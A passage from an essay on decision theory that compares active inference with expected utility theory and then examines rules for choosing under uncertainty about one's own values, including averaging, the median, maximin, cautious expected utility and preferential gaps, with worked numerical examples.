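An apple scores −0.29 and an orange −1.39. Every increase in q raises the average, so the agent should always take an apple.

The other is to minimise the divergence:

q log (q/0.75) + (1 − q) log [(1 − q)/0.25]

This is lowest at q = 0.75, where it is zero. The agent should therefore randomise, taking an apple three times in four.

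| Chance of an apple | Average log-probability | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.29 | 0.29 |
| 75% | −0.56 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.84 | 0.14 |
| 0% | −1.39 | 1.39 |

An agent that minimises divergence prefers a coin flip between the fruits to a guaranteed apple, and it would accept a chance of an apple as low as 40% in place of the guaranteed one. No utility function can produce these preferences, so the agent violates the independence axiom, as did the students who paid for a coin toss between two lotteries.

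A taste for variety differs from a preference for a probability distribution over outcomes. Someone filling a basket with 100 pieces of fruit may want 75 apples and 25 oranges because each extra apple is worth less to her than the one before. Expected utility theory can represent this by treating the whole basket as the outcome, and she would then want that basket for certain. Choosing a single piece of fruit at random would give her no variety.

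Readers debated this case in the comments on Alexander's (2018) essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy*. Eli Sennesh, a doctoral student who worked with Friston's methods, wrote that a goal specifies how often a person wants to see one outcome rather than others. Another reader asked why she would want anything but apples if apples were worth 3 units to her and oranges 1, and she never tired of apples.

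Sennesh asked why such a person would ever spend money on oranges. She could sensibly pay 1 unit for an orange when the alternative is no fruit, and still take the apple whenever both are free. Sennesh then proposed a lottery with equal chances of three apples or one orange that let her pay 3 units to raise the expected number of apples by one. Sennesh expected her to pay too much, but she would also lose a third of an orange on average, so the change is worth only about 2.67 units to her and she would refuse.

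Much of the disagreement came from using the same percentages in three ways. Sennesh described them as how often a person wants each outcome to happen, as her degree of belief that each outcome *should* happen, and as the relative prices she would pay. Only the first gives her a reason to vary her choices. If she is 75% sure that she should have an apple rather than an orange, and choosing wrongly would be equally bad either way, she should take the apple every time. The same is true if she would trade three oranges for one apple.

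### Is expected utility a special case?

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who joined the same debate, gave a standard way to turn utilities into a target:

p(x) = e^(u(x))/Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = u(x) − log Z, so the average log-probability is the expected utility minus a constant, and both rank actions identically. For example, utilities of 1.10 for an apple and 0 for an orange give the target of 75% and 25%. *Active Inference with People* (2026), which applies active inference to the design of experiments, goes in the other direction: it starts from the target probability and uses its log as the reward.

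If utility is read as log-probability, a target distribution is a utility function in another notation. An outcome with probability zero then has a utility of minus infinity, so the agent must refuse any action with a nonzero chance of producing it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom rules out such preferences. Any bounded utility function over a finite list of outcomes can be converted into a distribution. Sennesh claimed this for all bounded utility functions, but it fails when the list is infinite, because the lower bound on utility makes the terms e^(u(x)) add up to infinity and no Z can make the probabilities sum to 1.

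The reading also depends on how finely we describe outcomes. Suppose the apples come in four equally good varieties, and we divide their 75% equally among them. Each variety has a target probability of 18.75%, which is less than the 25% for oranges. An agent that maximises average log-probability should then switch to oranges, although only the labels on the apples have changed. The logit rule had a similar problem with the red and blue buses. Utilities avoid this problem because each variety gets the utility that apples had before.

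Another objection, from a commenter called vV_Vv, is that multiplying the utilities by a constant changes the target, even though von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have no fixed scale. In vV_Vv's example, one outcome has a utility of 0.001 and the other 0. Action A leads to the better outcome with a probability of 99%, and action B with a probability of 50%. An expected utility maximiser picks A. But the target gives each outcome a probability of almost exactly half, so A has a divergence of 0.64 and B has almost none. An agent that minimises divergence therefore picks B.

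Multiplying the utilities by 10,000 leaves the expected utility maximiser's preferences unchanged, but the target now gives the better outcome a probability of 99.995%. The divergence is 0.04 for A and 4.31 for B, so the agent that minimises divergence switches to A. Christiano agreed that predicting behaviour requires a "temperature" as well as preferences, and that the original formula favours actions with unpredictable results.

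We can see both points in a general formula. Let β be the number by which we multiply the utilities before making the target. Substituting the target into the divergence gives

D(q‖p) = −H(q) − β × EU + log Z

where H(q) = −Σ q(x) log q(x) is the entropy of the forecast. Z is the same for every action, so minimising the divergence amounts to maximising

EU + H(q)/β

The agent maximises expected utility plus a bonus for unpredictable outcomes. The bonus shrinks as β grows. In the fruit example, a β of 2 turns the odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, and a β of 10 turns them into 59,049 to 1, so the agent almost always takes an apple.

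Expected utility is a limiting case of active inference. In *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) obtain it from expected free energy by removing ambiguity and what they call relative risk. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) instead splits expected free energy into the information an action provides and the value of its outcomes, then removes the information term.

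This is correct as mathematics, but it doesn't show that the more general theory is a better guide to choice. That depends on whether the additional terms are worth having. Proponents say the bonus for unpredictability keeps an agent's options open, but someone who flips a coin to choose her fruit has no more options than someone who picks an apple, and only knows less about what she will get.

### The maze and the mountains

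Sajid and colleagues supported their case with a simulation of a T-shaped maze. One arm contains a reward and the other a punishment, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which is which. An agent has two moves and can't leave an arm once it has entered. The active inference agent went to the cue first, while the expected utility agent assigned no added value to doing so and performed badly.

Kuhn objects that an expected utility maximiser would also go to the cue if it compared complete plans. Guessing an arm has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, while checking the cue and then collecting the reward has a utility of 1. The simulated agent failed because it ignored what it could do with the information, and expected utility theory does not require an agent to ignore that.

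In another version, the agent can leave the wrong arm and correct its mistake. Guessing then yields a total reward of 2 or 0 with equal chances, and checking the cue first yields 1 for certain. An agent whose utility equals its reward is indifferent. But if utility is the square root of reward, guessing has an expected utility of 0.71 and checking has 1. Kuhn concludes that an ordinary risk-averse utility function is enough to produce the cautious behaviour.

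Kuhn's paraglider example also shows the difference. A risk-averse expected utility maximiser prefers a 60% chance of reaching 1 kilometre on the lower mountain to a 40% chance of reaching 1.5 kilometres on the higher one. For the active inference agent, Kuhn makes a target distribution by using height as the utility, with a β of 1. The target is about 12% for the chasm, 33% for the lower summit and 55% for the higher one.

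The average height is 0.6 for both mountains. The forecasts are also equally unpredictable. One is 60–40 and the other 40–60, so each has an entropy of 0.67. Both actions have a divergence of 0.83, so the agent is indifferent between them.

A defender of active inference could base the target distribution on the square root of height instead, and the agent would then choose the lower mountain. Kuhn accepts this but thinks letting each agent have its own utility function is hard to reconcile with the physical principles from which proponents derive the theory.

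Even this repair doesn't make the agent cautious in general. The paraglider might also have the option of a 0.6-kilometre hill that they are sure to climb. With square-root utility, the hill scores 0.77 and the lower mountain 0.60, so a risk-averse expected utility maximiser takes the hill. The active inference agent adds the entropy of each forecast, which is 0 for the hill and 0.67 for the mountain. The totals are 0.77 and 1.27, so this agent takes the mountain. It would take the hill only if β were above about 3.9. The formula therefore rewards the spread of outcomes, which Allais thought expected utility theory neglected and wanted to penalise.

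Kuhn also derives something close to active inference from expected utility theory by making deliberation costly. Let P be the distribution of outcomes that a person starts with and Q the one she reaches by deliberating. She chooses Q to maximise

EU(Q) − D(Q‖P)/β

A person starts with a distribution P over outcomes and chooses a final distribution Q, with a penalty that grows as Q moves away from P. Her best choice makes Q(x) proportional to P(x)e^(βu(x)), where u(x) is her utility for outcome x. If P assigns every outcome the same probability, this is the logit rule with a noise scale of 1/β.

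Kuhn then uses this solution as a target distribution. If the agent can observe states directly, the resulting objective is the same as in active inference. If it can't, the two objectives differ by one term, the average entropy of the observations.

The derivation connects the theories, but it depends on the questionable step of treating a formula that describes a person's limits as a description of her aims. In the model where deliberation takes effort, choosing apples 75% of the time is a compromise, and she would be better off with an apple every time if thinking took no effort. Once the 75% becomes her target, getting an apple every time would count as a failure.

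### Telling beliefs and values apart

An observer who sees only a person's choices may be unable to tell that person's beliefs from her desires. The walker with the umbrella, who thinks the chance of rain is 60%, could make the same choices as someone who thinks it is 20% but whose utilities depend on the weather.

| | Probability | Utility of taking the umbrella | Utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
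| First walker, rain | 60% | 5 | 0 |
| First walker, dry | 40% | 5 | 10 |
| Second walker, rain | 20% | 15 | 0 |
| Second walker, dry | 80% | 2.5 | 5 |

Both walkers get an expected utility of 5 from taking the umbrella and 4 from leaving it. The second walker thinks rain is a third as likely as the first does and dry weather twice as likely, but her utilities are three times as large in rain and half as large in dry weather. Probability times utility is therefore the same for both walkers in each state, so they will make the same choice between any two acts whose utilities we adjust in this way.

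Watching how the walkers respond to new evidence doesn't help, because their choices continue to match. If both hear a forecast and agree on how often it is right, Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities for each state by the same factor, apart from an overall constant.

Savage's axioms don't remove the problem. They require a person to *rank* outcomes the same way in rain and sunshine, but his theory also has to assume that staying dry with an umbrella is worth the same in both, and the axioms don't establish that.

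In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the difficulty arises even when every complete outcome has one fixed utility. Suppose a day can go well or badly. One person thinks the chances are equal and assigns utilities of 1 and −1. Another thinks it will go well with a probability of 75% and assigns utilities of ⅔ and −2. If an event would give the first person a probability p of a good day, she values it at

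2p − 1

while the second person values the same event at

(2p − 1)/(p + ½)

Both numbers rise with p, so the two people rank every event identically. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory can fully separate probability from utility only when utilities have no upper or lower limit.

These examples don't show that beliefs and values are the same thing, because the observer could ask each walker how likely she thinks rain is. Joyce (1999) argues, in discussing Bolker's theorem, that it is wrong-headed to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of preference. If he is right, we should expect choices alone to leave something out, and we also need direct evidence about beliefs. An economist who defines belief through choice can't appeal to that evidence so easily.

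### Wanting something and expecting it

Critics of active inference object that it merges belief and desire. A person should change a belief that doesn't fit the world, but she may have reason to change the world if it doesn't fit her desire. A hiker who wants water but thinks she is unlikely to find it should look for a stream, not raise her estimate of finding one.

The 2009 paper gave critics some grounds for concern. It used the problem of a car in a valley that has to build up momentum before it can climb out. According to Sennesh, the researchers trained the simulated car to expect the successful path, then switched off learning. The car could then reduce its prediction errors only by moving, so it climbed the hill. Sennesh called this "downright cheating". The expected path had become the car's goal, and the car could not revise that expectation when the evidence went against it.

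A related worry is that an agent that only wanted to avoid surprise could lock itself in a dark room. Friston and colleagues accepted in the 2009 paper that this fairly describes going to bed, but pointed out that nobody can stay in bed for long, because surprising states such as dehydration eventually follow. Alexander objected that a world of creatures who want to stay in bed, and get up grudgingly to stay alive, is very different from ours. In Sennesh's account, animals also have built-in expectations about their bodies, such as their energy levels and readiness for action. An animal that stayed in a dark room would soon depart from these expectations, even though nothing it saw or heard would surprise it.

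Christiano distinguished two procedures that people might describe as minimising prediction error. In the first, an agent translates its preferences into optimistic beliefs about its own actions and then acts on those beliefs. This is equivalent to forming ordinary beliefs and acting to get what it wants. In the second, which is the only one with a dark room problem, the agent plans its future to make its observations easy to predict. That might mean reading a textbook or sitting in the dark.

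Another reply is that "belief" is a technical term in this literature. A commenter in *I don’t get it, what does FEP/Active Inference give you for understanding* explains that it just means a probability distribution, so calling a goal a belief does not imply that the agent expects the goal to be met. This answers the objection to the wording, but the distribution for what the agent wants must also be kept separate in the mathematics from the one for what it expects.

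*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have often used the same symbol for the observations an agent prefers and the observations its model predicts. It quotes a 2019 paper that treated the two as identical and compared the agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm what he already believes. The 2026 paper instead uses separate distributions for the forecast and the target. This answers the objection mathematically, but it gives up the idea that one distribution can represent both belief and desire.

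*The utilitarian brain* (2024) proposes a way to test the separation. Its framework has one factor for information and another for reward, so researchers could compare how much each contributes to behaviour. If rewards explained choices that information could not, a theory based only on reducing surprise would be incomplete.

### Where the target comes from

The rest of active inference doesn't determine the target distribution, so somebody has to specify it. Torresan and colleagues used agents that had to cross their three-by-three grid to test how much this choice matters. They compared hard goals with soft ones, and they also gave some agents a separate target for every step to mark out a path, which they call goal shaping. They trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

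Agents with hard goals and a marked path did best, and all ten succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft goals and a marked path took longer to learn and occasionally failed later. Without a marked path, both kinds of agent learned more slowly, and their performance dropped sharply around episode 50. But they discovered all six routes to the goal, while the agents with a marked path mostly kept to one.

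The unguided agents also rated some failing plans above successful ones, because they didn't know where those plans led. A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a hard target gives the goal square 92% and each of the other eight squares 1%. The divergence at a single step is

- 0.08 if the agent is certain to be on the goal square
- 1.91 if it thinks all nine squares are equally likely
- 4.61 if it is certain to be on one particular wrong square.

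The shortest route takes four moves. If the agent knows the route, it is certain to be on a wrong square after each of the first three, so the plan scores 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.9. An unfamiliar plan, which might lead anywhere at every step, scores only 4 × 1.91 = 7.6, so the agent prefers the plan it doesn't understand. A marked path removes the problem because each square on the route is then the target for its own step, and the successful plan scores 4 × 0.08, or about 0.3.

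The agents still reached the goal in most episodes, partly because of how they chose each move. They added up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended each move and took the move with the highest total, rather than following the plan with the best score.

Torresan and colleagues suggest that soft goals can limit the mistaken preference for unfamiliar plans when there is no marked path. But softening a target can also make success less attractive. If the target gives the goal square 36% and each of the others 8%, being certain to reach the goal has a divergence of 1.02, while being equally likely to end up on any square has a divergence of only 0.16. As with the apples and oranges, the agent matches a spread-out target by spreading out its results. A designer who uses a soft target only to express a mild preference for the goal will get an agent that avoids reaching it too reliably.

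Champion and colleagues identify a different difficulty, which arises when an agent has targets for both the state of the world and its observations. Suppose a drinks machine contains either coffee or tea, and its faulty display names the right drink 60% of the time. An agent wants the display to read "coffee" 80% of the time. If c is the probability that the machine contains coffee, this requires

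0.6c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.8

The solution is c = 2, or a probability of 200%, which is impossible. Even if the machine always contained coffee, the display would show coffee only 60% of the time. A target for the display is consistent with some target for the machine's contents only if it lies between 40% and 60%.

An agent can avoid the conflict by having a target for only states or only observations. Champion and colleagues consider targets for states safer, since any such target implies a consistent one for observations. However, an agent that has to learn which states exist may start without a usable description of them, so its designer may have to specify what it should observe instead.

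## The 2010s and 2020s: what is lost by averaging over uncertain utilities

People often have to choose before they know what they will want. Suppose a traveller has to book her summer holiday in January. A seaside cottage would suit her in any mood. She would love a mountain trek if she feels adventurous in July but hate it if she feels worn out. She thinks there is a 60% chance that she will feel adventurous.

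| | Adventurous (60%) | Worn out (40%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Trek | 130 | −40 | 62 |

The trek's utility distribution has a slightly higher mean than the cottage's, so she books the trek if she goes by the mean.

Some people know all the relevant facts and are still unsure what is valuable. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, give the example of parents who wonder how valuable a child's autonomy is. In their model, a person gives each valuation she considers possible a probability of being correct. The most popular proposal is to choose the option with the highest average value under these probabilities, which is the calculation in the table.

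### The average is another utility function

Suppose she thinks that the utility functions u₁, u₂, … are correct with probabilities w₁, w₂, … For every outcome x, define

ū(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + …

This gives each outcome one number, so ū is itself a utility function. Now take a lottery in which outcome x has probability p(x). Its expected utility under uᵢ is Σₓ p(x)uᵢ(x), and the average of these expected utilities is

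Σᵢ wᵢ [Σₓ p(x)uᵢ(x)] = Σₓ p(x) [Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ(x)] = Σₓ p(x)ū(x)

Both sides add the same products in a different order, so a person who averages over her possible utility functions ranks every lottery as she would if she were certain that ū was correct. She satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. She is also indifferent to how much her possible utilities vary around their average, so a holiday worth 62 in either mood would be as good to her as the trek.

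So replacing a utility number with a distribution makes no difference to these choices if she then takes the mean. It does make a difference if she can learn something first. If she can wait until July to book, she will take the trek when she feels adventurous and the cottage when she feels worn out, which is worth

0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 60 = 102

Waiting is worth 40 more than booking the trek now. Someone certain that the trek was worth 62 and the cottage 60 would see no point in waiting, and those two means aren't enough to calculate the figure of 102. The loss comes from averaging over her moods too early. As with morning and evening coffee, expected utility theory handles the case correctly if the trek counts as a separate outcome in each mood.

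The proof also assumes that every function she considers equates a lottery's value with its expected utility. Dietrich and Jabarian allow for valuations that don't. Suppose she is equally unsure between ordinary expected utility and Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², and one outcome is worth 0 and another 100 on both views. A coin flip between the outcomes is worth 50 on the first view and 25 on the second, so the average is 37.5. But if she first averages the two views' values for each outcome and then applies the probabilities, she gets 50. "Maximise expected value" can mean either calculation, and Dietrich and Jabarian show that different versions of the rule lead to different decisions and different attitudes to risk.

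### Changing the units changes the answer

Just as we could double the coffee drinker's morning scale, we can halve all the traveller's utilities for the adventurous mood without changing any choice she would make in that mood, but this changes her mean utilities.

| | Adventurous (60%) | Worn out (40%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage | 30 | 60 | 42 |
| Trek | 65 | −40 | 23 |

The cottage now wins easily. Shrinking the adventurous scale by only 5% would have been enough to reverse the original result. Boutilier (2003) calls this kind of average "expected expected utility" and warns that decisions based on it are sensitive to how we represent each utility function.

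One remedy is to give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) does when it estimates how reliably people and language models choose the better option. This is harmless for a single function, but averaging several functions scaled this way assumes that the stakes are equally high in every context. If the cottage and the trek are the only outcomes, the trek scores 0.6 and the cottage 0.4. Suppose she could also stay at home, which is worth −10 to her when adventurous and 60 when worn out. The adventurous scale now runs from −10 to 130, so the cottage's score on it rises from 0 to 0.5. The cottage's mean becomes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, which is higher than the trek's 0.6. Staying at home scores only 0.4, so she wouldn't choose it, yet including it has switched her choice from the trek to the cottage.

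Other scaling conventions give different averages. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a person's values by the weights she puts on several features of an outcome, and scales them so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1. Neither convention changes her ranking of outcomes. But suppose there is a one-half probability that she cares only about the first of two features, and a one-half probability that she cares equally about both. The averaged weights then have a ratio of 3 to 1 under the first convention and about 2.4 to 1 under the second.

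The traveller can set a common scale by considering gambles that mix her moods, as the coffee drinker did with her mornings and evenings. It is harder to see how somebody could do this for two rival moral theories. Dietrich and Jabarian suggest that comparisons are easier to justify between theories of a similar type, such as those that all value equality but to different degrees.

Averaging requires only a common unit, but a worst-case rule also requires a common zero point. If we add 110 to both utilities in the worn-out mood, both means rise by 44 and the trek stays 2 ahead. However, the trek's lowest utility rises from −40 to 70 while the cottage's stays at 60, so the worst-case rule switches from the cottage to the trek. Someone who abandons the mean because she can't compare units therefore can't simply use the worst case instead.

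### Alternatives to the mean

Several rules take the spread into account. If we list the results from worst to best, the median is the one halfway up, and a low quantile is one nearer the bottom, such as the one 10% of the way up. A tail average is the mean of the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst half. A worst-case rule, also called maximin, uses only the lowest result.

| Rule | Cottage | Trek | Choice |
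|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 62 | Trek |
| Median | 60 | 130 | Trek |
| 10% quantile | 60 | −40 | Cottage |
| Average of worst half | 60 | −6 | Cottage |
| Worst case | 60 | −40 | Cottage |

For the trek, the worst half consists of the 40% chance of −40 and a further 10% chance of 130, so its average is (0.4 × −40 + 0.1 × 130)/0.5 = −6. Averaging over the worst half is Buchak's rule with a risk function that gives no weight to any chance of improvement below one half.

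The median would still favour the trek if the bad result were −1,000,000, because that result has a probability below one half, so maximising the median is not a cautious rule here. Armstrong (2015), in *Median utility rather than mean?*, defends it for other reasons. The median exists for some distributions that have no mean, and it requires only an ordering of the possible results. It also resists "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises an enormous reward. If utility has no upper limit, a big enough promise can outweigh any fixed doubt about whether the stranger will keep it, so somebody who maximises the mean may have to pay. Somebody who maximises the median refuses, because she will probably get nothing.

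But a traveller who chooses by the median violates the independence and continuity axioms. Suppose there is a 20% chance that her trip will be cancelled whatever she books, and that a cancelled trip is worth 0. The trek then has only a 48% chance of yielding 130, so its median drops to 0, while the cottage's stays at 60, and she books the cottage. If she then hears that the trip will go ahead, the trek's median returns to 130 and she wants to switch. *Against Expected Utility* accepts that a simple median rule leads to inconsistent decisions over time. It recommends choosing a whole policy in advance, which has the same drawback as resolute choice.

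The tail average and the low quantile also violate independence. Suppose the traveller has a 50% chance of winning a dream holiday worth 200, which would replace whichever trip she books. The worst half of her prospects is then the half in which she doesn't win. It averages 62 for the trek and 60 for the cottage, so the tail-average rule switches to the trek. If the chance of winning is 80%, the probability of a miserable trek is only 8%, so the 10% quantile is also higher for the trek.

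A worst-case rule ignores probabilities. Under this rule, the traveller would reject the trek even if the chance of feeling worn out were one in a million, and would rate the two holidays as equally good if both carried a tiny risk of an accident with a utility of −1,000. The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2* presents the rule as one for people who cannot quantify their uncertainty, and it is more plausible in that case.

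John Rawls nevertheless recommended this rule for people choosing the principles of their society without knowing who they would be. John Harsanyi argued that they should maximise expected utility. Dietrich and Jabarian point out that choosing without knowing your own identity and values has the same formal structure as choosing without knowing which values are correct. The arguments therefore apply in part to uncertainty about values, though a person in Rawls's scenario is also choosing for everybody else.

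### How finely to divide the cases

Unlike the mean, these rules can also depend on how a person divides up the possibilities. Suppose the trek's value of 130 when the traveller feels adventurous is itself an average. She has a 20% chance of feeling very adventurous, when the trek is worth 300, and a 40% chance of feeling mildly adventurous, when it is worth 45. The mean is still 62, but the median falls from 130 to 45, which is less than the cottage's 60. If she instead lumps all her moods together as "July", the trek has a single value of 62, and even the worst-case rule picks it.

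A rule that ignores small risks has a similar problem. If she ignores every risk below 1%, she must count a 1.5% risk of injury on the trek, but she can ignore the same risk if she describes it as fifteen separate risks of 0.1%, such as lightning and rockfall. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* makes this objection to probability thresholds in general. She can avoid the problem by adding up the risks before she applies the threshold, but then she needs a reason to group them as "injury" rather than more broadly or narrowly.

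### Do the rivals work better over a lifetime?

Armstrong concedes that the median does badly when choices are considered in isolation. Suppose a driver's lifetime risk of a fatal crash that a seat belt would prevent is under 50%. Wearing a belt is slightly inconvenient, so under a median rule that considers only seat belts, she should never wear one.

Armstrong's answer is to choose one policy for all of life's decisions. A driver who neglected every safety precaution would probably die, so a median rule would recommend most of them. But it would recommend no more once the chance of death was just below 50%. Accounting for injuries makes the rule more cautious, because injuries are more common than deaths and a policy that avoids them tends to avoid deaths too.

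The median also approaches the mean when someone takes many independent gambles. Suppose a ticket costs 30p and has a 40% chance of paying £1. The median result of buying one ticket is a loss of 30p, but the median result of buying a hundred is a profit of £10, the same as the mean.

A commenter objected that house insurance is still worthless to someone who maximises the median. If losing her house puts her in the worse half of possible lives with or without the insurance money, the payout can't affect the median. Armstrong replied that she should consider insurance together with all her other decisions, and the commenter answered that this works only if the effects of those decisions combine in a fairly simple way.

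Uncertainty about what a person values raises a further difficulty. If the traveller's mood varied independently each summer, the variation would average out over many holidays. But if she is unsure whether she is an adventurous person, a hundred treks would be worth either 13,000 or −4,000, with the same 60% and 40% chances as before. Repetition does not bring the median closer to the mean, because the value of every trek depends on the same unknown fact.

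Another commenter proposed a compromise, which was to draw several results at random from the distribution, average them, repeat this many times, and take the median of the averages. With samples of one, this is the ordinary median, which is 130 for the trek. With samples of three it is about 73, and with very large samples it approaches the mean of 62. Samples of 100 would roughly ignore events with a probability below 1%. The commenter admitted that there was no objective way to choose the sample size.

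### Counting caution twice

The usual defence of the mean is that a person's utilities already include her dislike of bad results. If so, a further penalty for spread counts that dislike twice.

In the holiday example, the cottage's utility of 60 is 100/170, or about 59%, of the way up the scale from −40 to 130. If the traveller's utilities came from her choices among gambles, she finds the cottage as good as a 59% chance of an adventurous trek and a 41% chance of a miserable one. The real trek offers a 60% chance of adventure, so she should prefer it to the cottage, and a rule that subtracts something for spread would go against that preference. If she still hesitates, perhaps −40 understates how much she would hate the bad trek. If its utility were below −45, she would choose the cottage.

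This also answers part of the complaint that someone who chooses by the mean will predictably lose when she can gamble only once. *On expected utility, part 2* argues that a gamble can be worth taking even if it will probably fail, as when lives are at stake. It adds that the theory requires consistency but doesn't determine what is worth the risk. The traveller has to decide for herself how bad a miserable trek would be.

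The defence is strong if the numbers come from gambles across both moods, as they do here. As with Bernoulli's utilities, it is weaker if she arrived at them by judging how good each holiday would be, and Dietrich and Jabarian doubt that a gamble's correct value must always be the average value of its outcomes. The defence does not help if she measured her utilities separately in each mood, because her caution about gambles *within* a mood does not show how she regards uncertainty over which mood she will be in. As Allais's problems showed, it also fails for anyone whose preferences violate independence.

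### Caution about which utility function to use

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, avoid the problem of units by comparing sums of money instead of utilities. In their model, as in Agranov and Ortoleva's model of deliberate randomising, a person with several utility functions values a gamble at the lowest of its certainty equivalents. Rescaling a utility function doesn't change its certainty equivalents, so the choice of units doesn't affect the comparison.

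For example, someone may feel that a 50% chance of $10,000 is worth between $3,500 and $4,500 to her. If we ask how much she would pay for it, she cautiously says no more than $3,500. A guaranteed $3,000 is worth $3,000 under every utility function, so her caution affects only how she values gambles.

This is enough to produce Allais's common ratio effect. One of the paper's examples uses two utility functions,

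u₁(x) = −e^(−0.0002x) and u₂(x) = x^0.8

| | Value under u₁ | Value under u₂ | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $2,904 | $3,026 | $2,904 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $598 | $530 | $530 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | $583 | $535 | $535 |

She prefers the certain $3,000 in the first pair and the chance of $4,000 in the second. Each utility function satisfies independence, but u₁ gives the lower valuation in one case and u₂ in the other. Averaging the two functions could not produce these choices, because the average is a single utility function and so also satisfies independence.

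Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024) extend the idea to goods such as the coffee mugs discussed earlier. Someone unsure whether a mug is worth $3 or $7 to her may cautiously refuse to pay more than $3 for it or sell it for less than $7. In this account, the gap between the two prices reflects her uncertainty about her own tastes.

### Two agents and a cake

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has used a cake to illustrate what averaging can lose when two agents merge into one. In a simple version, each agent cares only about its own share and values every slice equally. If the merged agent gives their utilities equal weight, its utility is

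½ × (first share) + ½ × (second share) = ½

however it divides the cake. It sees no difference between an equal split and giving one agent everything. If the weights were 51% and 49%, it would give the whole cake to the first agent. Two agents who insisted on a fair division before they merged could therefore end up as an agent with no interest in fairness.

One reply is that real people value the first slice of cake more than the last. If each agent's utility is the square root of its share, an equal split gives an average utility of 0.71, compared with 0.5 for giving one agent the whole cake. The merged agent then splits the cake equally, though only because this gives the highest average utility.

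That doesn't help if they can't cut the cake. Tossing a coin for it seems fairer than handing it to the first agent, but both have the same average utility. A defender of averaging can include the procedure in the outcome, just as regret can be included in Allais's problem, so that winning the cake in a fair coin toss is better than getting it through favouritism.

A different reply uses a theorem of Harsanyi's, which Dietrich and Jabarian discuss. If the two agents and the merged agent satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the merged agent respects any preference that the two share, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Anyone who rejects weighted sums must give up one of these conditions. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the original agents could bargain over them. But no choice of weights can make the merged agent strictly prefer the coin toss to giving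 the cake to either agent, because that preference violates independence.

The example is a better objection to averaging across people than to averaging over one person's uncertainty. If a woman is 60% sure she wants chocolate cake and 40% sure she wants vanilla, choosing chocolate isn't unfair to anybody, because the 40% measures her own doubt and not a second person's preference.

### When there are no weights

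All the rules above need a set of utility functions, and the mean also needs a probability for each function. Sometimes these probabilities describe an observer's ignorance. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025), for example, assumes that a person has a true utility function that the modeller only partly knows. Asking the person more questions can narrow the set of possible functions.

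Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a person's preferences may not fit any single utility function. In one of their examples, a person can stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, yet not consider them equally good. They call this a preferential gap and cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people's preferences are incomplete in this way.

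A small improvement can distinguish a gap from indifference. If she were indifferent, a slightly better salary abroad would settle the matter. If she has a gap, she may still be unable to choose. Suppose staying scores 9 for freedom and 2 for security, and emigrating scores 1 and 8. If w is the weight on freedom, staying is better when

9w + 2(1 − w) > w + 8(1 − w)

which means that w is above 0.43. Suppose her values settle only that w lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. Some of the permitted weights favour staying and others favour leaving. If the security abroad rises to 8.5, the dividing line moves only to 0.45, so the gap remains.

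Averaging over w treats it as an unknown fact about her. An analyst who puts a uniform probability distribution on w would take its mean of 0.45 and conclude that she should stay, by 5.15 to 4.85 at the original scores. But if her values determine only the range, she has no true weight for the distribution to describe, and a different distribution over the same range could give a different answer.

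Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest keeping a separate number for each value, or an interval of utilities, so that the gap stays visible. They also propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values, then weighs those values against one another as far as she can in the context, and finally acts on a ranking that may be incomplete. This describes her more accurately, but she still has to decide whether to emigrate, so the third stage needs a rule for choosing between options she can't rank. One possible rule, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues summarise as "when in doubt, go with certainty", turns an incomplete ranking of lotteries into their cautious model. This rule doesn't help when both options are risky in different ways, unless she can first convert each into a sum of money.

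### Measuring the welfare of people with imprecise preferences

Gaps like these cause trouble for economists who measure welfare by what people want. Many of them correct inconsistent choices by working out what a person would prefer if she were rational, an approach called preference purification. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) grants for the sake of argument that expected utility theory is right about rationality, so that people ought to have precise preferences. But Thoma objects that a person may have several precise sets of preferences she could rationally adopt, and that until she adopts one, her welfare may be indeterminate.

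Thoma describes three sources of imprecision, one of which is that some desires are vague. In a row of flats that runs from tacky to tasteful, neighbouring flats might differ by as little as one ornate golden door handle. A tenant who wants a tasteful flat is indifferent between any two neighbouring flats but prefers the last flat to the first, which violates transitivity. To be consistent, she must draw a line somewhere, but her desire for a tasteful flat doesn't determine where.

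Other desires are precise, but a person may not know how to trade them off. Thoma compares three flats.

| | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

A tenant who counts advantages prefers D to C, E to D, and C to E. She has to break this cycle, and she could reasonably do so by giving up any one of the three preferences.

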